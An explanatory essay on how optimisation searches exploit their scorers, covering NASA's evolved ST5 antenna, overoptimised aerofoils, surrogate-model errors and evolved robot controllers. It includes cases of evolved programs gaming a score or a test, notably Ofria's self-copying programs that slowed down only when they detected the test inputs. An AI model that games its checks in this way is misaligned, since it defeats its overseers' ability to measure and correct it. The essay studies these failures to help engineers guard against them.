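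This score has a floor, which limits one danger of strong selection because a huge error in the simulated gain would help a design no more than a small one. If NEC4 wrongly computed a gain of 20 dBic for some odd shape, that shape would score no better than one with 0.5 dBic everywhere. An error could still make a bad antenna look compliant.

The non-branching algorithm used a cruder score, which added up the squared shortfalls below 3 dBic at the two frequencies and ignored VSWR. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) reports that the best antennas from the two algorithms performed very similarly when built. This suggests that success did not depend on the exact formula, but one antenna from each algorithm is weak evidence.

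To allow for imperfect manufacture, the group also had the branching algorithm score each candidate several times, with small random changes to its joint angles and wire radii, and keep the worst result. A design that worked only when built exactly as specified would score badly, as would a circuit that worked on only one chip under Thompson's proposal to score each circuit on ten. Lohn and colleagues report that antennas evolved with this noise tended to work over a broader range of frequencies than those evolved without it.

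The satellite's metal body affects how the antenna radiates, but at 13 to 15 wavelengths across, it was too large to simulate for every candidate. The group therefore modeled it in NEC4 as an infinite flat sheet. Before building anything, they checked this simplification by simulating promising designs on a flat surface with the size and shape of the satellite's top.

### The first antenna, and the change of orbit

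The computer took about 10 hours to produce the initial design, according to a NASA announcement carried by SpaceNews. The group built the best antenna from each algorithm. They tested ST5-3-10, the one from the branching algorithm, in a chamber with radio-absorbing walls at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Lohn and colleagues report that it met all of the mission's performance requirements, with a gain of 2 to 4 dB over a wide range of angles.

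But the VSWR they measured was slightly above the limits. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment. For this one requirement, "compliant" was their prediction of the result after they corrected the mismatch.

While the first antenna, ST5-3-10, was going through flight-qualification tests, the mission changed its launch vehicle and moved to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40° from its axis, about a third of the signal strength from an antenna radiating equally in all directions. ST5-3-10 could not meet this requirement because its four-way symmetry prevented it from radiating straight along its axis. The original score did not include that region because it was irrelevant in the original orbit.

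Linden, Hornby and colleagues described the redesign in 2006. They replaced the four arms with a single bent wire and ruled out branches because they had found branching antennas difficult to build precisely enough. The satellites would spin at about 40 revolutions per minute, so the gain had to stay even all the way round. The team therefore replaced the outlier term with one that penalised variation in gain around each circle of directions, and kept the VSWR term.

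They also gave each angle its own target t, lower threshold f and weight. A gain g now earned the penalty

- 0 if g is at least t
- t − g if g lies between f and t
- (t − f) + 3(f − g) if g is below f

multiplied by the weight for that angle. With a target of 2 dBic and a threshold of 0, a gain of 1 dBic costs 1 point and a gain of −1 dBic costs 5. The weights were highest between 40° and 80°.

| Quantity | Original requirement | Target in the original score | Requirement after the change | Target in the revised score |
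|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain below 40° | none | not scored | at least −5 dBic | 2 dBic, low weight |
| Gain from 40° to 80° | at least 0 dBic | 0.5 dBic | at least 0 dBic | 2 dBic, high weight |
| Gain at 85° and 90° | none | 0.5 dBic | none | −3 dBic, low weight |
| VSWR when transmitting | below 1.2 | 1.1 | below 1.2 | 1.1 |
| VSWR when receiving | below 1.5 | 1.1 | below 1.5 | 1.1 |

Within a month of the change, the group had evolved two new antennas and built prototypes. Both performed acceptably in tests, as Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005) report in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna*. One of them, ST5-33-142-7, passed its chamber test at Goddard and won approval for the mission. According to Tech Briefs, which publishes summaries of NASA technology, flight-qualified versions went onto the spacecraft. Three copies flew successfully until 30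 June 2006.

### Comparison with the conventional antenna

The ST5 mission had also hired a contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, to design an antenna by ordinary methods. Its engineers produced a quadrifilar helix, an antenna made of four wires wound into a spiral.

The evolutionary group gave inconsistent accounts of how its antennas compared with the contractor's helix. In a 2004 entry for an award for designs that match human work, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote that their antenna met the mission requirements and the contractor's did not. In 2008, Lohn and colleagues called their two original antennas "comparable in performance" to the helix. But *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) says that both "outperformed" it.

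The 2003 paper explains part of the difference. Besides its formal requirements, the mission had issued a list of "desired" gains, which rose to 4 dBic at 90°. The mission's managers were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to those gains, and the contractor designed its helix to do so. The helix therefore missed the formal specification but satisfied the customer. It concentrated its gain at 75° to 90°, whereas the evolved antenna spread its gain more evenly. Which antenna is better depends on whether they are scored against the formal requirements or the desired gains.

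Tests on a mock-up of the satellite favoured the evolved design more clearly. Linden and colleagues give an efficiency of 38 per cent for two helices, 80 per cent for a helix with an evolved antenna, and 93 per cent for two evolved antennas. The mixed pair is the relevant one for the mission, since three evolved antennas on three satellites leave one place on each for another antenna. According to a bibliographer's note on the paper by Hornby and colleagues, NASA flew both kinds. The measured patterns that Linden and colleagues plot for the mixed pair come from an evolved antenna labelled ST5-104.33, not from the one that flew.

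Designing the evolved antenna and building its first prototype also took less work, about three person-months compared with five for the helix. The evolved antenna needed no phasing circuit, so it had fewer parts to design and build.

### Why the simulated score held up

The designers scored antennas on almost exactly what the mission required. NASA specified gain and VSWR values, and NEC4 calculates both. Most engineering proxies measure something much less closely related to the goal. The group also set targets stricter than the requirements. Lohn and colleagues say they chose a gain target of 0.5 dBic instead of 0 to leave room for simulation error. The revised score left a 2 dB margin over the most important angles.

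A written requirement is still a proxy for being able to communicate with the satellite. ST5-3-10 met the first specification but became useless when the orbit changed, and no improvement in the simulator would have prevented that.

It also helped that engineers can accurately calculate how metal wires radiate, and that every candidate was a wire antenna of the sort NEC4 handles. Thompson's circuit, by contrast, relied on some property of the chip that his simulation left out. The group later evolved an antenna element for another NASA satellite, TDRS-C. Linden and colleagues report that its laboratory results "correspond well with simulation", and they expect evolutionary design to work wherever a fast and accurate simulator exists. The infinite metal sheet shows that the simulator need not be accurate in every respect, provided that somebody checks the shortcuts before relying on the winning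 design.

The rule that every design had to be made of wire probably protected the result more than a small design space did, because it kept the search away from shapes that NEC4 could not model. The design space described by twelve numbers was small, but ST5-3-10 came from the open-ended drawing programs. Its program was needlessly long, with runs of up to a dozen rotations where two would have been enough.

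It is harder to judge how much the random changes to the geometry contributed. They addressed a real risk, since a hand-built wire antenna never matches its drawing exactly, but they could only protect against errors of the size and type that the group simulated. They did not account for how hard a branching antenna was to make, which the group learned by making one. Lohn and colleagues did not compare their algorithms with each other or with other methods, and did not repeat runs to collect statistics, so their results do not show how much each precaution helped.

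Building and measuring the antenna showed whether the simulator was accurate for this particular shape. It did not improve the simulator, but that matters less to someone deciding whether to launch the antenna. The chamber measurements did not depend on NEC4, so they were unaffected by its bugs, and with so few prototypes to choose between, the optimiser's curse was small. The test was affordable because the part was a few centimetres of bent wire.

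### Later radio-frequency hardware

More recent designers have used searches with less reliable scorers. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) describes an amplifier with a part whose metal layout is a grid of tiny squares, each filled or empty. A genetic algorithm chose the pattern. Fully simulating every candidate would have been slow, so the scorer was a surrogate model, a neural network trained to imitate the electromagnetic simulator. Such a model can misjudge unfamiliar patterns, but the finished amplifier delivered a measured 44 dBm, or about 25 watts, and stayed within 0.3 dB of that over its frequency range. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* used a similar search over a trained network to design three patterned surfaces that control radio waves, all of which were built.

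Antennas sometimes perform slightly worse when built than in simulation. In *Unsupervised Surrogate-Assisted Synthesis of Free-Form Planar Antenna Topologies for IoT Applications* (2026), a program designed flat antennas with irregular outlines that had to reflect no more than a tenth of the incoming power. Two of the antennas slightly exceeded that limit when built. The designers attributed the differences between simulation and measurement to manufacturing tolerances, because small changes in shape can noticeably alter such an antenna's performance. The ST5 group had tried to reduce this risk by randomly bending the wires in its simulations.

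*Constrained Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithm Variants for Design and Optimization* (2026) presents an evolved three-band antenna that has been simulated but not built or tested, and calls this a significant limitation. Some of the assumed material properties could not be confirmed, and an error in them would have affected every score in the search.

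## Aerofoils optimised for too few flight conditions

NASA specified the directions and frequencies at which the ST5 antenna had to work, and the search scored its candidates on nearly all of them. A wing has to work over a continuous range of speeds and loads, but designers usually score it at only a few points in that range. A search that minimises drag at those points can return a wing that performs well there and badly in between, even when the drag calculation is accurate.

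### The task and the scorer

An aerofoil is the cross-section of a wing. Designers usually look for the shape with the least drag for a given lift. Engineers state both forces as coefficients, which remove the effects of wing size, air density and speed. In level flight the lift has to equal the weight, so an aircraft needs a higher lift coefficient when it flies more slowly. Lift coefficients from 1.0 to 1.5 cover a narrow range of speeds, with the fastest only 22 per cent above the slowest. On jets, drag also depends strongly on the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound.

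The scorer is a flow solver, a program that calculates how air moves around a shape and adds up the forces. The designer also has to describe the shape by numbers that a search can change. Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, started from an existing aerofoil and moved each point of its surface in or out by

Δn(s) = Σₖ Gₖ · (1/k) · sin(kπs)

where s runs from 0 to 1 along the upper or lower surface and the numbers Gₖ are the free shape parameters. Each extra term allows finer ripples.

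Mark Drela's searches used gradients, so they were not black-box searches. His solver calculated how fast the drag would change with each Gₖ, and the search used those rates to choose changes that would reduce the drag.

### What happens with one condition

Drela first tried to improve the DAE-11, an aerofoil he had designed by traditional methods in 1987 for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. It was meant to work at lift coefficients from about 1.0 to 1.5, and he minimised its drag at 1.25. When he fixed only the lift, the search soon produced a very thin aerofoil that nobody could build. After several attempts, he settled on five further constraints: the thickness at two places, the angles at the front and rear edges, and the pitching moment, which is the wing's tendency to twist.

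With these constraints and 40 free parameters, Drela reports that drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25 fell by 13 per cent, though the drag coefficients he prints imply 16 per cent. He then calculated the drag at other lift coefficients and found that it had fallen only in a sharp dip around 1.25. As he raised the number of free parameters from 5 to 40, the dip became deeper and narrower, until the new aerofoil had less drag than the old one over almost no range of lift coefficients.

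A small bump on the surface caused both the gain and the loss. At the low speeds of a human-powered aircraft, the air next to the wing flows smoothly at first, then separates from the surface, becomes turbulent and reattaches further back. This leaves a pocket of nearly still air underneath, called a separation bubble, and the mixing where the flow reattaches adds drag. The search had added a bump that filled the bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump and formed a bigger bubble than the original wing would have had. At higher lift, the air became turbulent well ahead of the bump, which quickly increased friction and brought on a stall.

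The flow solver was right about the drag at 1.25, just as Thompson's circuit really did work within its narrow range of temperatures.

Drela found the same pattern at jet speeds, where most of the avoidable drag comes from a shock wave above the wing. He minimised the drag of the RAE 2822, a standard test aerofoil, at Mach 0.74. His first version cut the drag by 40 per cent but made the wing too thin on average to hold its main structure, because he had fixed the thickness at only one place. With a better structural constraint, the drag coefficient fell from 0.0178 to 0.0112, or 37 per cent. A slight bump halfway along the upper surface slowed the air gradually enough to remove the shock. At lower Mach numbers, the flattened surface ahead of the bump created a strong shock, and the drag was considerably higher than the original aerofoil's. Above Mach 0.74, another strong shock appeared and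 the drag rose steeply.

### Why a few more conditions only move the problem

Optimising at one condition is called single-point optimisation. The obvious remedy is multi-point optimisation, which minimises a weighted average of the drag at several conditions. A related method minimises drag at one main condition while limiting it at another. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* reports that such a limit gave low drag at the design Mach number without increasing drag at lower Mach numbers.

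Drela also optimised the DAE-11 for a weighted average of its drag at lift coefficients of 1.0 and 1.5, with the second counting twice as much. The resulting aerofoil had two bumps, one for each position of the bubble, and its drag curve had two dips with a hump between them. He still considered it worse than the original DAE-11, but better than the single-point design.

The invented drag figures in the table, for three aerofoils, show how an average can favour such a shape. They are in counts, where one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001.

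| Lift coefficient | Smooth | Two bumps | Three bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 92 | 94 |
| 1.125 | 98 | 112 | 110 |
| 1.25 | 97 | 116 | 92 |
| 1.375 | 99 | 113 | 111 |
| 1.5 | 104 | 96 | 98 |
| Average of 1.0 and 1.5 | 102 | 94 | 96 |
| Average of 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5 | 100.3 | 101.3 | 94.7 |
| Average of all five | 99.6 | 105.8 | 101 |

A search that scores only the two end conditions picks the aerofoil with two bumps, although it has more drag than the smooth one everywhere in between. Adding the middle condition reveals that extra drag, but the search can then pick the aerofoil with three bumps, which performs badly at 1.125 and 1.375. It picks the smooth aerofoil only when it scores all five conditions. The error does shrink as conditions are added. Averaged over all five, the two-bump aerofoil has 6.2 counts more drag than the smooth one, and the three-bump aerofoil has 1.4 counts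 more.

Drela's results followed this pattern. When the aerofoil was optimised at six lift coefficients from 0.8 to 1.6, the search used 90 parameters to make six bumps, each just tall enough to catch the separated air at one condition. The dips in the drag curve were much shallower, and the aerofoil was slightly better than the DAE-11 over the lower part of the range. Drela called the shape "rather silly" and thought that no aerodynamicist could have foreseen it. Optimising the RAE 2822 at two Mach numbers produced two bumps. Using four Mach numbers produced an aerofoil that looked smooth and was an attractive improvement on the original, but a plot of the pressure waves in the air showed a bump at each of the four shock positions.

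### How many conditions a free shape needs

Drela concluded that the number of flight conditions tested has to grow in proportion to the number of shape parameters. More parameters let a search adjust the surface on a finer scale, so it can fit a feature to a narrower range of conditions unless the tested conditions are closer together. The computation needed to score each candidate grows with the number of conditions. A designer can instead limit the curvature of the surface, but this amounts to removing parameters and may rule out the best designs.

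In *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) proved that, for a shape with m free parameters, at least m + 1 flight conditions are necessary to avoid tuning the design to the tested flight conditions.

The proof uses the gradient of the drag at each tested condition, a list of m numbers giving the effect of each parameter. If the search has minimised a weighted average of the drag over r conditions, the weighted sum of the r gradients is zero. Any one gradient is then a combination of the others, so together they cover at most r − 1 independent directions in the space of shapes. If r is no larger than m, at least one direction is perpendicular to all the gradients.

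Suppose the designer moves the shape a small distance t in that direction. The drag changes in proportion to t² at the tested conditions, but in proportion to t at almost any untested condition. If t is 0.01 and the constants of proportionality are about 1, the drag changes by about 0.0001 at the tested conditions and 0.01 at the untested one. By choosing the sign of t, the designer can reduce the drag at the untested condition while barely changing it at the tested ones. The search isn't guided towards this change because the score includes only the drag at the tested conditions.

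A shape with 20 parameters therefore needs at least 21 conditions. The theorem shows that a search with fewer conditions misses easy improvements. It does not show that the result is worse than the starting aerofoil, or that 21 conditions are enough.

### Robust design over a range

The designer's real aim is low drag over the whole range of conditions. One way to write it, for Mach numbers M that occur with probability density p(M), is to minimise the expected drag

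∫ C_D(shape, M) · p(M) dM

One approach is to minimise the average drag over a range of Mach numbers, and another is to minimise the highest drag in the range. A computer can evaluate either quantity only at a finite number of Mach numbers, so the aerofoil can still be optimised for too few flight conditions. Li and colleagues show that minimising the highest drag is as vulnerable to this problem as minimising the average.

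They compared three gradient-based methods of avoiding this, using only four Mach numbers between 0.7 and 0.8, and 20 shape parameters. The first was ordinary multi-point optimisation with fixed weights. The second, which Huyse had devised with Michael Lewis, shifts the four Mach numbers at random at every step, so that no bump can stay matched to them. The third was their own "profile" method. At each step it looks for the smallest change of shape that lowers the drag at all four Mach numbers by about the same percentage, and it stops when it finds no such change worth making.

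Li and colleagues then calculated the drag of the finished aerofoils at 24 Mach numbers across the range and compared it with that of the starting shape, the symmetrical NACA 0012 aerofoil.

| Method | Smallest drag reduction | Largest drag reduction | Average drag reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 46.2% | 89.4% | 81.1% |
| Randomly shifted Mach numbers | 49.6% | 89.4% | 82.6% |
| Profile method | 1.4% | 82.7% | 69.7% |

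As predicted, the fixed-weight aerofoil had a dip in drag at each of the four tested Mach numbers, but it still had less drag than the profile method's smooth aerofoil across the range. Dips in the drag curve are a sign that a design is tuned to its test conditions, and a designer has to look at the whole curve to know whether the tuning has done harm. The NACA 0012 has a strong shock near Mach 0.8, so it had plenty of drag to remove, whereas the DAE-11 was already a specialised design. The solver also left out the air's viscosity, so separation bubbles like those in Drela's first example could not form.

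After 25 steps, the fixed-weight search had removed most of the drag and its curve had no dips. The dips appeared in the last few steps, a mild form of overoptimisation that stopping early would have avoided.

Li and Padula reported that, in later tests that included viscosity, their robust strategy produced aerofoils at least as good as those of experienced design teams. But a robust design is robust only over the range of conditions the designer chose, which can be narrow. For example, *Robust Airfoil Design Optimization via a Bilevel Model-Based Methodology* (2026) describes using Bayesian optimisation to redesign the RAE 2822 for Mach numbers from 0.715 to 0.735, which took 217 flow simulations. Drela advised testing designs at conditions somewhat beyond the expected range.

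### The same failure without gradients

If the fault lies in the objective, a black-box search should produce the same flawed designs as a gradient method. Zingg, Nemec and Pulliam (2008), in *A comparative evaluation of genetic and gradient-based algorithms applied to aerodynamic optimization*, compared a genetic algorithm with a gradient method on the same aerofoils, objectives and constraints. The two converged to the same optimum on both single-point and multi-point problems, but the genetic algorithm needed 5 to 200 times as many evaluations. So if the best-scoring shape is a bad wing, either method will find it, given enough time. A black-box search limited to few evaluations may stop before it has made the finest bumps, but that protection disappears as computing gets cheaper.

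More direct evidence comes from *Comparing optimization under uncertainty and multi-point optimization for airfoil shape design*, a master's thesis from Purdue University. It used a genetic algorithm to optimise aerofoils for flight speeds drawn at random. The resulting aerofoils were no better than designs made for fixed speeds at the design conditions, but had at least 32 per cent less drag at other conditions. The fixed-speed designs had left room for a large improvement, as the theorem predicts.

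Drela's six-condition problem has since become a standard test. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) ran it with 18 shape parameters. A method with exact gradients, one that estimated gradients from small trial changes, and two that used no gradients (a particle swarm and an evolutionary search driven by a language model) all arrived at essentially the same shape. Bayesian optimisation settled on a worse shape, and two other language model systems found no acceptable one. *ShapeBench* does not report the drag between the six conditions, so these results do not show whether the common shape is good there. It also limited how much the surface could ripple, which is the kind of constraint Drela suggested for suppressing bumps.

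The failure therefore comes from scoring the aerofoil at too few flight conditions for how freely its shape can vary, whether or not the search is black-box.

### Checking the winner with a better solver

Recent searches often replace the flow solver with a surrogate model, which adds a second source of error to the score. In the six-condition problem, the surrogate was the neural network NeuralFoil. Fazliani and colleagues checked the winning designs with XFOIL, a conventional aerofoil program, and the two programs agreed to within 0.5 per cent for the best four methods. When they instead maximised the ratio of lift to drag at a single condition, NeuralFoil gave the winning designs a ratio of about 360, while XFOIL gave about 327, or 9 per cent less. Without constraints to keep the search near familiar shapes, NeuralFoil had predicted ratios of 400 to 700 for shapes that made no aerodynamic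 sense.

The same benchmark includes worse cases. Four search methods, some using gradients and some not, minimised a surrogate's estimate of a car's drag. All four reached the same shape, with a drooping rear that almost touched the road and 13 of its 20 parameters at their limits. No flow solver was available to check it. For a tailless aircraft, the searches found a stubby shape with roughly an eighth of the reference design's drag, according to the surrogate. When Fazliani and colleagues banned stubby shapes, the searches moved to a different corner of the design space, where the predicted drag was still unphysical.

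Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and efficient steady CFD from surrogate predictions through Newton–Krylov correction*, measured how far a search moves from its surrogate's training data. They collected 3,409 aerofoils that earlier optimisation runs had visited. Of these, 98 per cent were further from the training examples than 95 per cent of those examples were from one another. A test on randomly held-out aerofoils would not have revealed this, because most of those aerofoils resembled the training set.

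They then used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients, to redesign the RAE 2822 and another aerofoil, the OAT15A. Each shape had 26 parameters, and the score was its average drag at Mach 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. When a full flow solver recalculated the final designs, the surrogate's scores were off by 11.8 drag counts for the first aerofoil and 10.0 for the second. In a second version, the solver improved each of the surrogate's predictions during the search with up to six correction steps. The errors fell to 1.7 and 0.4 counts, and the final designs came close to those from a search that used the full solver throughout. A generation of 32 candidates took 70 seconds, compared with 1,080 with the full solver.

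This check could not reveal any error in the solver's turbulence model, because the same solver had produced the surrogate's training data. That would take a different solver or a wind tunnel. Lei and colleagues also rechecked the winning designs only at the three Mach numbers used in the search. By Li and colleagues' theorem, 26 free parameters require at least 27 conditions. The constraints on area and thickness reduce that number somewhat, but not to three.

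Checking the conditions in between would have taken little extra computation. The search scored about 1,700 candidates at three Mach numbers each, for a total of about 5,000 evaluations. Running one finished aerofoil through 24 Mach numbers would add less than half a per cent. Drela found the weaknesses of his single-point designs this way, using the same solver that had scored them.

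## Controllers evolved in simulation

A robot's controller is the program, often a small neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A search has to try thousands of candidate controllers, so researchers usually test them in a physics simulator. The simulator used to design the ST5 antennas made accurate predictions, but it only had to calculate one well-understood effect for one kind of object. A simulator of moving bodies has to handle collisions, friction and slipping feet, and it relies on approximations that a search can exploit.

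### Three exploits and how they came to light

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. In one account, from Karl Sims, simulated creatures fell over instead of walking. He also evolved creatures to swim, and some reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies.

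The fault lay in the simulator's use of Euler's method, which calculates the speed and acceleration of each part at one instant and assumes that they stay the same until the next. For a weight on a frictionless spring, whose energy should stay constant, each step of h seconds multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. At a thousand steps per second, a weight that swings once a second gains 4 per cent in energy every second, and one that swings ten times a second multiplies its energy by 51. Fast twitching added energy to Sims's creatures through the same error. Lehman and colleagues do not record how he noticed, but anyone watching the creatures could have seen that they swam too fast. After he fixed this and other faults, the search found ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

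In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Programs scored well if they kept the forces on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot low. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Suspicious, he looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and turned to the physics simulator. It stored the force as a number of limited size that rolled over to zero when the force was too large. The winning programs braked so violently that the simulator sometimes recorded no force.

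Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. He changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start, and some very tall creatures then appeared to jump nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first and swung the foot into the air without jumping. The new scoring rule had a loophole, as the first one did, and the simulated physics was not at fault.

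Feldt and Krcah each investigated because a score was better than they expected. They would have had less reason to look if the exploit had improved the score by only a few per cent.

### A test that became part of the search

In a fourth account, Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always used the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so the system did not delete them.

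Ofria made the test inputs as random as the normal ones. This helped, but some programs then used their speed-up only part of the time, and a program that used it half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He solved this by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Only the programs that happened to slow down during the test survived, although none had any concept of a test. Any test that determines which candidates survive is therefore part of the scorer, even if the researcher intends it as a safeguard. A test is held out only if its results never influence the search.

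### Why the anecdotes give no failure rate

The 2018 preprint of the collection contains 32 anecdotes, which the organisers chose from 90 that researchers sent in response to a call on mailing lists. Nobody knows how many searches these researchers had run without incident, so the collection can't show how often a search exploits its scorer. The organisers also asked for surprises and picked the best ones, which favours spectacular failures, but the collection could not include exploits that nobody noticed. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of practitioners on how common such surprises are, though a survey would also miss unnoticed exploits.

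The anecdotes do show that faults can survive long use by careful people. An evolution strategy playing the arcade game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that exploited a bug and raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug, even though people had played the game for decades.

### The gap between simulation and reality

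A simulator with no outright bugs still differs from the world. Researchers in evolutionary robotics call the resulting loss of performance the "reality gap", and Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured it on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Every motor swung to and fro in the same rhythm. The angle of motor i at time t was

75° · (dᵢ · p₁ − p₂ · sin(2πt − φᵢ))

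where dᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the leg, and φᵢ is a fixed delay. The search could change only p₁, which sets the posture, and p₂, which sets the size of the swing. The score was the distance walked in 10 seconds.

In ten runs, the best controllers covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation (standard deviation 55 mm) and 411 mm on the real robot (standard deviation 425 mm). All ten runs did about equally well in simulation, so the simulated results were of little use for predicting the large differences on the robot.

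The design space had only two parameters, so Mouret and colleagues could map all of it, using 5,500 trials on the robot and another 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map has four main peaks, while the real one seems to have a single important peak, and the high-scoring areas of the two maps overlap only in a small zone. In one corner of the map, controllers scored very well in simulation and very badly in reality, mainly because the simulator could not accurately reproduce feet slipping on the floor and because small errors grow quickly in a gait that keeps the robot off balance. Nothing steers an optimiser away from such gaits, whereas most engineers know roughly where their simulator is wrong and avoid relying on it there.

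*Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018) points out that researchers can avoid the gap completely by evolving controllers on the robot itself. However, the conditions of use may still differ from those of the search. For example, Thompson's circuit evolved on a real chip and faltered when the room cooled. Real trials are also slow. Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997) cites a search for obstacle-avoiding controllers that took 65 hours to complete 100 generations on a robot.

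### How much noise to add

Another remedy is to add random errors to the simulated sensors and motors, so that a controller has to tolerate some inaccuracy. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across that senses nearby objects by infrared light. They evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. For each task they ran five searches with no noise, five with the amount of noise they had measured on the real robot, and five with double that amount. They then loaded the controllers onto the robot and scored by eye, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

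| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Driving towards a lamp | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Each score is the average of five subjective marks, so small differences mean little, but the measured amount of noise gave the best match on both tasks. The failures at the other two levels explain why. Without noise, one search produced a controller that circled the room by turning exactly 90 degrees at every wall. A real Khepera never turns exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off course and hit things on the side where its controller ignored the sensors.

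A search can exploit simulator noise, like any other feature of the simulator, if the noise is present in every trial. In a simulator with twice the real robot's noise, a search produced a controller that depended on the noise. It steered by two light sensors, one on each side. When the robot faced the lamp, the light on each sensor was slightly too weak to register, but the extra noise regularly pushed both readings over the threshold and the robot drove forwards. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

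### Making a simulator's quirks unreliable

Jakobi concluded that a simulator should vary from one trial to the next. His method separates the features that correspond to something real and that the task requires from all the others, which exist only because the simulation had to contain something. These other features vary widely between trials, so that no controller can score well consistently by using them. The features in the first group vary slightly, to cover inevitable modelling errors.

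Removing a simulator quirk from some trials can stop the search from selecting a controller that exploits it. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that one controller scores 100 when the quirk is present and 20 when it is absent, while another always scores 80. If every trial contains the quirk, the search keeps the first controller. If only half of them do, the first averages 60 and loses. Over many trials, the second wins whenever the quirk appears in fewer than three-quarters of them.

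Jakobi tried this on a task that requires memory. A Khepera robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on one side, reaches a T-junction, and must turn towards the side where the light was. His simulator had about 300 lines of code and could not represent a T-junction. It simulated a straight corridor, then abruptly moved the robot into the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. The second corridor had a solid wall behind the robot, where a real maze has an opening, so the simulator returned high, low or random sensor readings for that stretch, depending on the trial. Corridor width and length, the robot's starting angle and the size of the lit section also changed between trials. Each controller's score was its average over ten trials.

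A search took about four hours in simulation. Jakobi estimated that the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. He loaded one typical controller onto a Khepera and tested it 60 times in a real maze, 20 times at each of three corridor widths, and it turned the right way every time. One of those widths was 11 cm, outside the simulation's range of 13 to 23 cm. With 60 successes in 60 trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that this controller's failure rate in those mazes is no higher than 5 per cent.

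His other test used a larger robot that had to tell a white triangle from a white square with a camera. Controllers that earlier researchers had evolved on the robot itself were about 80 per cent reliable under particular lighting, but failed completely when overhead lamps flashed on and off at different rates. Jakobi's simulator specified only that a point on a white shape looks brighter than a point on a black wall, and varied everything else about brightness. He reports that the resulting controllers coped well with extremely noisy real conditions. In this case, a crude but variable simulator produced more robust controllers than real trials under steady lighting.

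This variation makes the search harder. Jakobi first reused the earlier researchers' type of neural network for the triangle task, but repeated runs failed to find a controller that could cope with so much variation, and he had to switch to a different type. The designer also has to identify the simulator's quirks in order to vary them, and Jakobi admits that they can be hard to spot. Mouret and colleagues object that he gave no general method for deciding what to vary and by how much, and that this is especially hard to know for legged robots.

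### Randomised simulation for learned policies

Engineers who train robot policies by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) use much the same idea, which they call "domain randomisation". Before each practice run, the simulator draws new values for quantities such as friction, the robot's mass, motor strength and sensor delay. Training improves the policy's average reward over these draws. This is the same calculation as minimising an aerofoil's average drag over a range of speeds, and it has the same weakness, because the policy is robust only over the range the engineers chose.

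The real robot may fall outside the range of simulated conditions if that range is too narrow, while too wide a range may make training fail, as it did in Jakobi's first attempts at the triangle task, or produce a cautious policy that is mediocre everywhere. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, consider varied conditions necessary for crossing the reality gap, but say that researchers still lack methods for choosing suitable ranges, which is essentially the objection to Jakobi's method. A simulator also cannot randomise an effect that it leaves out. If it treats the floor as rigid, varying the friction will not prepare a policy for carpet.

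### Learning where the simulator is right

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux's transferability approach uses a few real trials to find out which controllers the simulator models accurately, without changing the simulator. It assumes that the simulator is accurate for at least some good controllers. This was true of the four-legged robot, since many controllers made it walk more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality.

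The search has two goals, a long simulated walk and a good match between simulation and reality. The program has to predict the match for most controllers. After each real trial, it records how far the robot's path was from the simulated one. It predicts the mismatch for an untested controller by taking a weighted average of the recorded mismatches, with more weight on controllers whose simulated behaviour was similar in distance walked, average body height and final heading. Suppose two tested controllers had mismatches of 0 and 80, and a new controller's simulated behaviour is three times as far from the second's as from the first's. If the weights fall with the square of the distance, the predicted mismatch is 8.

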